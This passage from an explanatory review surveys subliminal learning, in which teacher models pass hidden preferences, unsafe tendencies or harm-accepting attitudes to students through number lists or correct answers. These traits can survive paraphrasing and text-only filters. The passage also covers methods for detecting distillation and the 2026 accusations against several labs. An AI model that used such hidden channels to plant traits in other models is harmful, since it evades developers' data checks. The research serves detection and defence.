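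Blank and colleagues steered OLMo 3 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own direction for a trait, and measured whether this helped the model predict text that the other model had written with the same trait. Steering reliably helped a model predict text from a copy of itself. But steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers and no better at predicting Qwen's ordinary text about the trait. The result fits the idea that side effects differ between models, but it is only indirect evidence about what a student would learn, because the study didn't train a student on another model's numbers.

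Letter counting didn't pass between families either. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a model from another family, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% before training. All three scores are close to the 9.1% that a model would get by always giving the same answer, since the test has 11 equally common answers. Nemotron could hardly count letters before training, while Qwen already had some ability that training could strengthen. Nemotron's failure may have as much to do with its starting ability as with its family, since even a student from the teacher's own base model couldn't learn to predict the random network from sampled text.

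### Transfer without a shared start

The most systematic test of what the models must share for a trait to pass is *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), by Tang, Anand and Paulo. They used small models without post-training, from two families whose developers had released several versions with controlled differences. The traits were preferences, mostly for animals, with a few for trees and colours. They fine-tuned each teacher to have a preference, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. They measured the student's preference as the probability it gave to the animal's name as the next token after a prompt about favourites.

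The researchers trained thousands of students with different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. By chance, this would rarely happen in more than about 6% of runs. The last column gives the median gain in the runs that passed this test, in percentage points:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
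| **Pythia, 160 million parameters** | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo, 1 billion parameters** | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
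| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **Across sizes and designs** | | |
| Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia 160M and OLMo 1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every row of the table, and Tang and colleagues conclude that teacher and student needn't share starting weights, data order, corpus, size or architecture. But among Pythia models of the same size and design, changing both the starting weights and the data order cut the median gain from 35.3 points to 0.8, even though the medians leave out every failed run.

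This explains much of the conflict with the earlier null results. Cloud and colleagues measured how often chat models named an animal, with only five runs for each pair of GPT models, so they could easily have missed a gain of a point or two. Tang and colleagues measured probabilities over thousands of runs and looked for any excess of successes. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The earlier claim that transfer needs a shared or closely matched base model is therefore too strong, but such a match is still a good predictor of a large effect.

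The signal may also differ between models. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's lists with numbers in random order, each appearing as often as it did among the teacher's first numbers. Between copies of the same model, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's own numbers in GPT-4.1 nano, most of the effect disappeared. Number frequencies are a much simpler pattern than number order. If associations between numbers and words come partly from the training text, frequencies might also carry a preference between models with different starting weights, though the researchers didn't test that.

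Transfer across models was far easier in on-policy distillation. The students continued passages of ordinary text, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the animal. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Pythia and OLMo models and of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Much of the signal was visible in the teacher's probabilities. Although the text never mentioned bears, bear-related words appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing 43 tokens for animal names from the loss almost eliminated transfer from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one. Transfer between copies of the same model fell sharply but didn't disappear. A filter that checks only the text can therefore miss such a trait.

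Two conditions seem to remain. All the pairs had the same or similar tokenisers, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the effect would survive a very different one. Both models also need enough pretraining. Pythia developed the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one at different times, and some checkpoints were good teachers but poor students. A transfer may therefore fail because one model is a poor teacher or student, as well as because the two models differ. The 160-million-parameter Pythia, for instance, passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them.

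### More data, clearer traits

Most of the early experiments used about 10,000 examples, far fewer than many commercial distillation datasets contain. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied this number. With few examples, students often acquired a related trait instead of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved tigers might produce a student that preferred lions. As the number of examples grew from 1,000 to 40,000, the number of cases in which the teacher's favourite animal stood out most in the student's preferences rose from 2 to 14 out of 16.

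Dong and colleagues found that the traits became clearer with more distinct examples, even when the total stayed at 60,000 rows. A hostile teacher's influence also grew with more distinct examples. Language-model judges rated 10.7% of its student's answers unsafe after 10,000 number lists and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. A developer who first tests a small sample of the data could therefore underestimate what the full dataset will teach.

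More data also helped traits pass between families, though animal and plant preferences were weaker and noisier than within a family. In another experiment, the researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was a particular model, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen, then trained a Gemma student on the teacher's off-topic data with all model names removed. For each of five identities, the student came to rank the assigned identity first after 20,000 to 100,000 examples. Some of the earlier failures might therefore have become small successes with more data.

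### Attitudes in ordinary answers

In *Imprinting* (2026), Tang and Yen looked for unintended traits in correct answers to science and mathematics questions, which developers use for distillation more often than lists of numbers. They trained two versions of the teacher, Qwen3-32B, on 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of a goal and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve.

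The students came from three other models, including IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test placed each student in charge of a task and asked it to choose between its goal and an option that avoided a stated risk to people. The table shows how often students chose to avoid the harm, in per cent:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
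| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |

The students also got better at the questions, as intended. An attitude passed between different base models through useful, correct answers. Its effect was much larger than most of the gains seen when numbers were passed between different Pythia and OLMo models.

To find the signal, Tang and Yen gave both teachers the same partial answers and marked the positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These made up only about 2% of positions and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss shrank the gap between the two students from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions had no such effect, which suggests that the marked positions carried much of the attitude, but not all of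 it.

Paraphrasing didn't remove the attitude. Each of the three student models rewrote the teachers' answers before training, and in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained more cautious. The signal that carries the attitude therefore can't depend entirely on the exact sequence of tokens. It may lie in which points an answer mentions or how it weighs them. A careful reader might notice this over thousands of answers, even if no single answer reveals it. Such a trait is harder to detect than open praise of owls but easier than a pattern in numbers.

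The effect was weaker with a Mistral model as the teacher, and Granite hardly responded. The students also showed no consistent change in how often they complied with plainly harmful requests. Tang and Yen deliberately trained the attitudes into their teachers, so the study doesn't show how strongly the natural differences between two companies' models would pass to a student. But the attitude was hard to remove once a student had acquired it. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers made both Qwen2.5 students more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm in only 39.3% of cases, compared with 52.1% for the original teacher's student.

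### Hidden transfer as a test of likeness

Subliminal learning depends on details that other comparisons between models leave out. Two models might both represent owls as birds that hunt at night, because both learned this from text. Learning from text does much less to make them alike in how a stronger liking for owls changes a list of numbers. Such links between preferences and numbers depend heavily on each model's starting weights and the course of its training. If number lists pass a preference between copies of one model but hardly at all to another model, the two models must differ in many of these links, even if each concept has similar neighbours in both models' representations.

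The way neurons are numbered can't by itself explain the difference. If engineers renumbered all of a model's neurons and rearranged its weights to match, it would give the same outputs and respond to training in the same way, so it would still learn from the numbers the original generated. Shared design and data aren't enough either, since Pythia models that had both in common, but not their starting weights or data order, passed on very little. Similarly, in on-policy distillation of intended skills, same-origin teachers changed a student's behaviour more broadly than other teachers did.

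Weak transfer is evidence against the strongest form of shared thinking, in which different models have the same internal workings, including accidental side effects. It is less relevant to the steps models use to solve problems. Two models could both carry a digit when they add and still have entirely different links between owls and numbers. Attitudes in ordinary answers, by contrast, can pass between model families because both models have learned much the same associations between words and what they imply, a likeness that shared statistics alone could produce.

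## Does likeness show that one model was trained on another?

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up the teacher's attitudes and turns of phrase, so a trait shared by two models might show that one was trained on the other's outputs. In 2026, American companies and the US government accused several Chinese laboratories of copying models in this way. But models with no teacher in common also agree on many things, so a shared trait is evidence of copying only if it would be less likely without copying.

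### How much a shared trait proves

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a trait supports the suspicion that model A trained on model B's outputs:

likelihood ratio = P(A has the trait, if it trained on B's outputs) / P(A has the trait, if it didn't)

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an investigator already thinks there is a 20% chance that A trained on B's outputs, which means odds of 1 to 4. All the numbers in this table are invented:

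| Trait that A shares with B | Chance if A trained on B | Chance if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares time to a river | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Credits a proverb to the same nonexistent author | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 94% |

Mentioning the river hardly changes the probability that a model was trained on B, because almost any model would mention it. Mentioning the nonexistent author raises that probability a lot, even though most students of B wouldn't have picked up the mistake.

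The baseline, which is the chance of the trait appearing without copying, is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the false credit also appears on a popular web page, the baseline might be 10% instead of 0.5%. The ratio would then be 3, and the new probability of copying only 43%. Adding more traits may not help much. Two rare traits would have a combined ratio of 3,600 if they were independent, but if both came from the same web page, the second would add almost no evidence.

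Even a very close match between two models doesn't show what caused it. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer made almost exactly the same mistakes. The two are almost certainly linked, but they could share weights, training data or a teacher, and the match alone doesn't show which model came first.

### When a model gives another model's name

A rival company's chatbot may introduce itself as ChatGPT, which looks like evidence of copying, even if its developer never sent ChatGPT a prompt. People have posted huge numbers of ChatGPT conversations online, and some of them end up in pretraining collections. A model trained on enough text containing "I am ChatGPT" may repeat it when someone asks who it is.

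Developers also usually teach a model its own name in post-training. As a result, many models trained on ChatGPT's output would never identify themselves as ChatGPT. A wrong name is better evidence of training on another model's output if it belongs to a model so new that little text about it has reached the web.

The name a model gives itself can even point to the wrong teacher. Dong and colleagues' Gemma student came to favour the identity "GPT" or "Claude", although its real teacher was a Qwen model using that identity.

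### Recognising a model by its text

A model's style is often more distinctive than the name it gives. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and asked it to name the author of the rest. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

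| Text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1 |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8 |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4 |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9 |
| Layout only (headings, lists, bold type) | 73.1 |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1 |
| Letters in random order | 39.1 |

This is compatible with the finding by Qiu and colleagues that models say similar things, because a classifier can combine many small differences. Suppose ten independent habits, such as opening with "Certainly", are each twice as common in ChatGPT's answers as in Claude's. ChatGPT is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as Claude to produce an answer with all ten, even if both models would give the same advice.

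Since most of the accuracy remains after paraphrasing and translation, Sun and colleagues conclude that the models also differ in content. Some of the remaining accuracy may still come from form, because a paraphrase can keep an answer's length and the order of its points. A one-paragraph summary removes more of the form, and accuracy falls much further, though it is still nearly three times that of guessing.

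These habits pass to students. The researchers fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. Style is therefore good evidence of what text a model learned from. But the two models in the first experiment became hard to tell apart even though neither had trained on the other.

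A classifier can mislead when the real author isn't among its options. Sun and colleagues added Microsoft's Phi-4 to the group, then left out each model in turn and used a classifier trained on the other five to attribute its answers. The classifier trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. It was limited to those five options, so this shows only that ChatGPT's style was the closest of the five. The classifier trained without ChatGPT attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, but Phi-4 came out after GPT-4o, so GPT-4o can't have been trained on its output. Influence in the other direction is more plausible, since Phi-4's training data included a lot of text written by models.

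### Naming a student's teacher

Identifying a student model's teacher is harder than identifying a text's author, because the student has habits of its own. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (*Who Taught You That?*, 2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, then tried to identify each copy's teacher from the copy's own text.

Two obvious methods of identifying a student model's teacher did little better than chance. One measured how similar the student's text was to each candidate teacher's, and the other checked which candidate best predicted the student's text. In one case, Gemma predicted its own student's summaries much less well than those of other students.

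Grammatical patterns worked better. Wadhwa and colleagues reduced sentences to sequences of four parts of speech, so that "the old house on" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, preposition. A classifier using the 50 most common sequences identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. Short sequences of words did almost as well, at 44% to 68%. The researchers didn't test any undistilled models, so we don't know how often the classifier would assign a teacher with high confidence to a model that had none.

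Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by measuring how a model had changed. They compared the suspected student with a reference, ideally an earlier version of the same model, and gave each candidate teacher a score:

score = reference's loss on the candidate's text − student's loss on the same text

The loss is low when a model finds the text predictable. An invented example shows why the reference matters:

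| Candidate | Reference's loss | Student's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A's text is more predictable than B's for the student, but it was also more predictable for the reference, perhaps because A's writing is simple. B's text became much more predictable between the reference and the student, so B is more likely to be the teacher. Liu and colleagues also compared a student with its earlier self when they traced sentences, but they already knew which model was the teacher.

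Rawat and colleagues first tested their method on 19 small students they had trained themselves, with four candidate teachers. It identified the right teacher every time. Choosing the candidate whose text the student predicted best was right for only two of the 19, fewer than guessing would get. The researchers then tested the method on seven public models whose developers had trained them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With ten candidates, it identified R1 for all seven.

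These results depended on R1's full reasoning. When the researchers used only its final answers, the method failed for all seven models. This seriously limits outside investigators, because many companies hide their commercial models' full reasoning. The tests also used the student's original model as the reference, and an investigator may not have that model.

A correct match also reveals little about how much the student gained. In one experiment, the method could identify the teacher of a 1.5-billion-parameter student that had trained on just 32 examples.

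### How often the test accuses the wrong model

Naming the best of several candidates is different from deciding whether any of them was the teacher. For that decision, Rawat and colleagues required the best candidate to beat the second by more than a set threshold, on two sets of prompts. To measure false accusations, they removed the real teacher from the list and ran the test again:

| Students | Real teacher detected | Wrong teacher accused |
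|---|---|---|
| Their own, threshold set using the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Their own, threshold set using other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public students of R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Six of the missed detections involved the same teacher, a Llama model that doesn't write long reasoning. The second row is the closest to a dispute over a new model, because no known students of that model would be available yet for setting the threshold. Its likelihood ratio is (13/19)/(5/19), or 2.6, so a positive result would raise a 20% suspicion to only 39%. Even zero false accusations in 19 tests is weak reassurance, because a test that wrongly accused 15% of models would produce that result about one time in 20.

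All of these students had been distilled from some teacher, even when that teacher wasn't on the list, so the false-accusation rate for undistilled models could be higher or lower. Rawat and colleagues included models they presumed to be undistilled in only one test, which looks for traces of OpenAI's o1. That model often uses characters outside the basic English set, and its students assign higher probability to such characters. All four known students of o1 tested positive, but so did three of the nine other models. The signal was weaker in those three, though the strongest was about 65% of the weakest signal among the known students.

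The researchers also applied their main method to models with disputed or unknown histories. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, R1 was clearly the strongest candidate teacher. R1 came out after the preview version of QwQ, which served as the reference, and before the final version, so the dates fit. But any training in long reasoning might make R1's text more predictable, and several of the other candidates don't show their reasoning in full. If QwQ did learn from R1, it was a poor control in the study by Matos and colleagues.

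For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, the two highest-ranked candidates were R1 and the preview of QwQ. Taken literally, this ranking would mean that OpenAI had trained on Chinese models' outputs. Rawat and colleagues suggest that o1 may instead have influenced R1 and QwQ, and that OpenAI could also have used o1 to train GPT-OSS. They had no good reference model for this test, so they used GPT-2 XL, which is far older.

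When the researchers tested R1 itself, o1 and QwQ's preview ranked near the top. R1 also favoured o1's unusual characters about 13 times as strongly as any of the known students did, which suggests that the measure depends heavily on the reference, here another older model. The researchers call all these results preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

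### Usage records and public disputes

A company that serves a model can also look for copying by examining who sent it requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

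Anthropic did not rely on likeness between the models for any of this. It cited network addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Two teams training on the same web pages would not easily explain this behaviour.

If the attributions are right, the records show that the laboratories collected Claude's outputs, but not which outputs they used in training or how much those outputs helped. The amounts were large enough to matter. Li, Cao and colleagues needed only about 17,000 solutions to make a model much better at mathematics, although a laboratory's own best model would have less to learn. Usage records can also reveal copying that a comparison of style would miss. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade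 answers, and a student model could learn from those grades without being trained on any of Claude's prose.

Outsiders can't check the records, and the companies making the accusations compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for chip export restrictions, which it already supported. OpenAI, also a competitor, provides some corroboration. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

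Anthropic linked another campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks, to Alibaba, according to the news site CyberScoop. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime. He said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold China back. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. Distillation is common throughout the industry, but that doesn't show whether Alibaba collected Claude's outputs.

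In July, the US government accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. China rejected the claim and said that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment. Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that researchers saw a lack of evidence for distillation and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, because a developer can design a new architecture and still train it on another model's text.

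In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), went further in a joint advisory. They named six companies and asserted that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They also claimed that the collected outputs were used to train particular models, including DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which usage records alone can't establish.

At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with" distillation, which is more cautious than saying a rival had trained on the results. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked a core group of the accounts involved to people working for Moonshot. OpenAI published no technical evidence for that link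 and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons.

A provider could plant a mark in its own model's outputs to connect its usage records to a rival's finished model. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) uses a stand-in for the unknown student to choose tokens that will leave the most detectable trace after training. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, this method was more reliable than earlier ones, with little loss of quality, even when the student's architecture was unknown. Because the provider chooses the mark, it should be able to estimate how often an unrelated model would show it by chance. That estimate would be too low if customers posted many marked answers online, because any developer's pretraining data might then include them.
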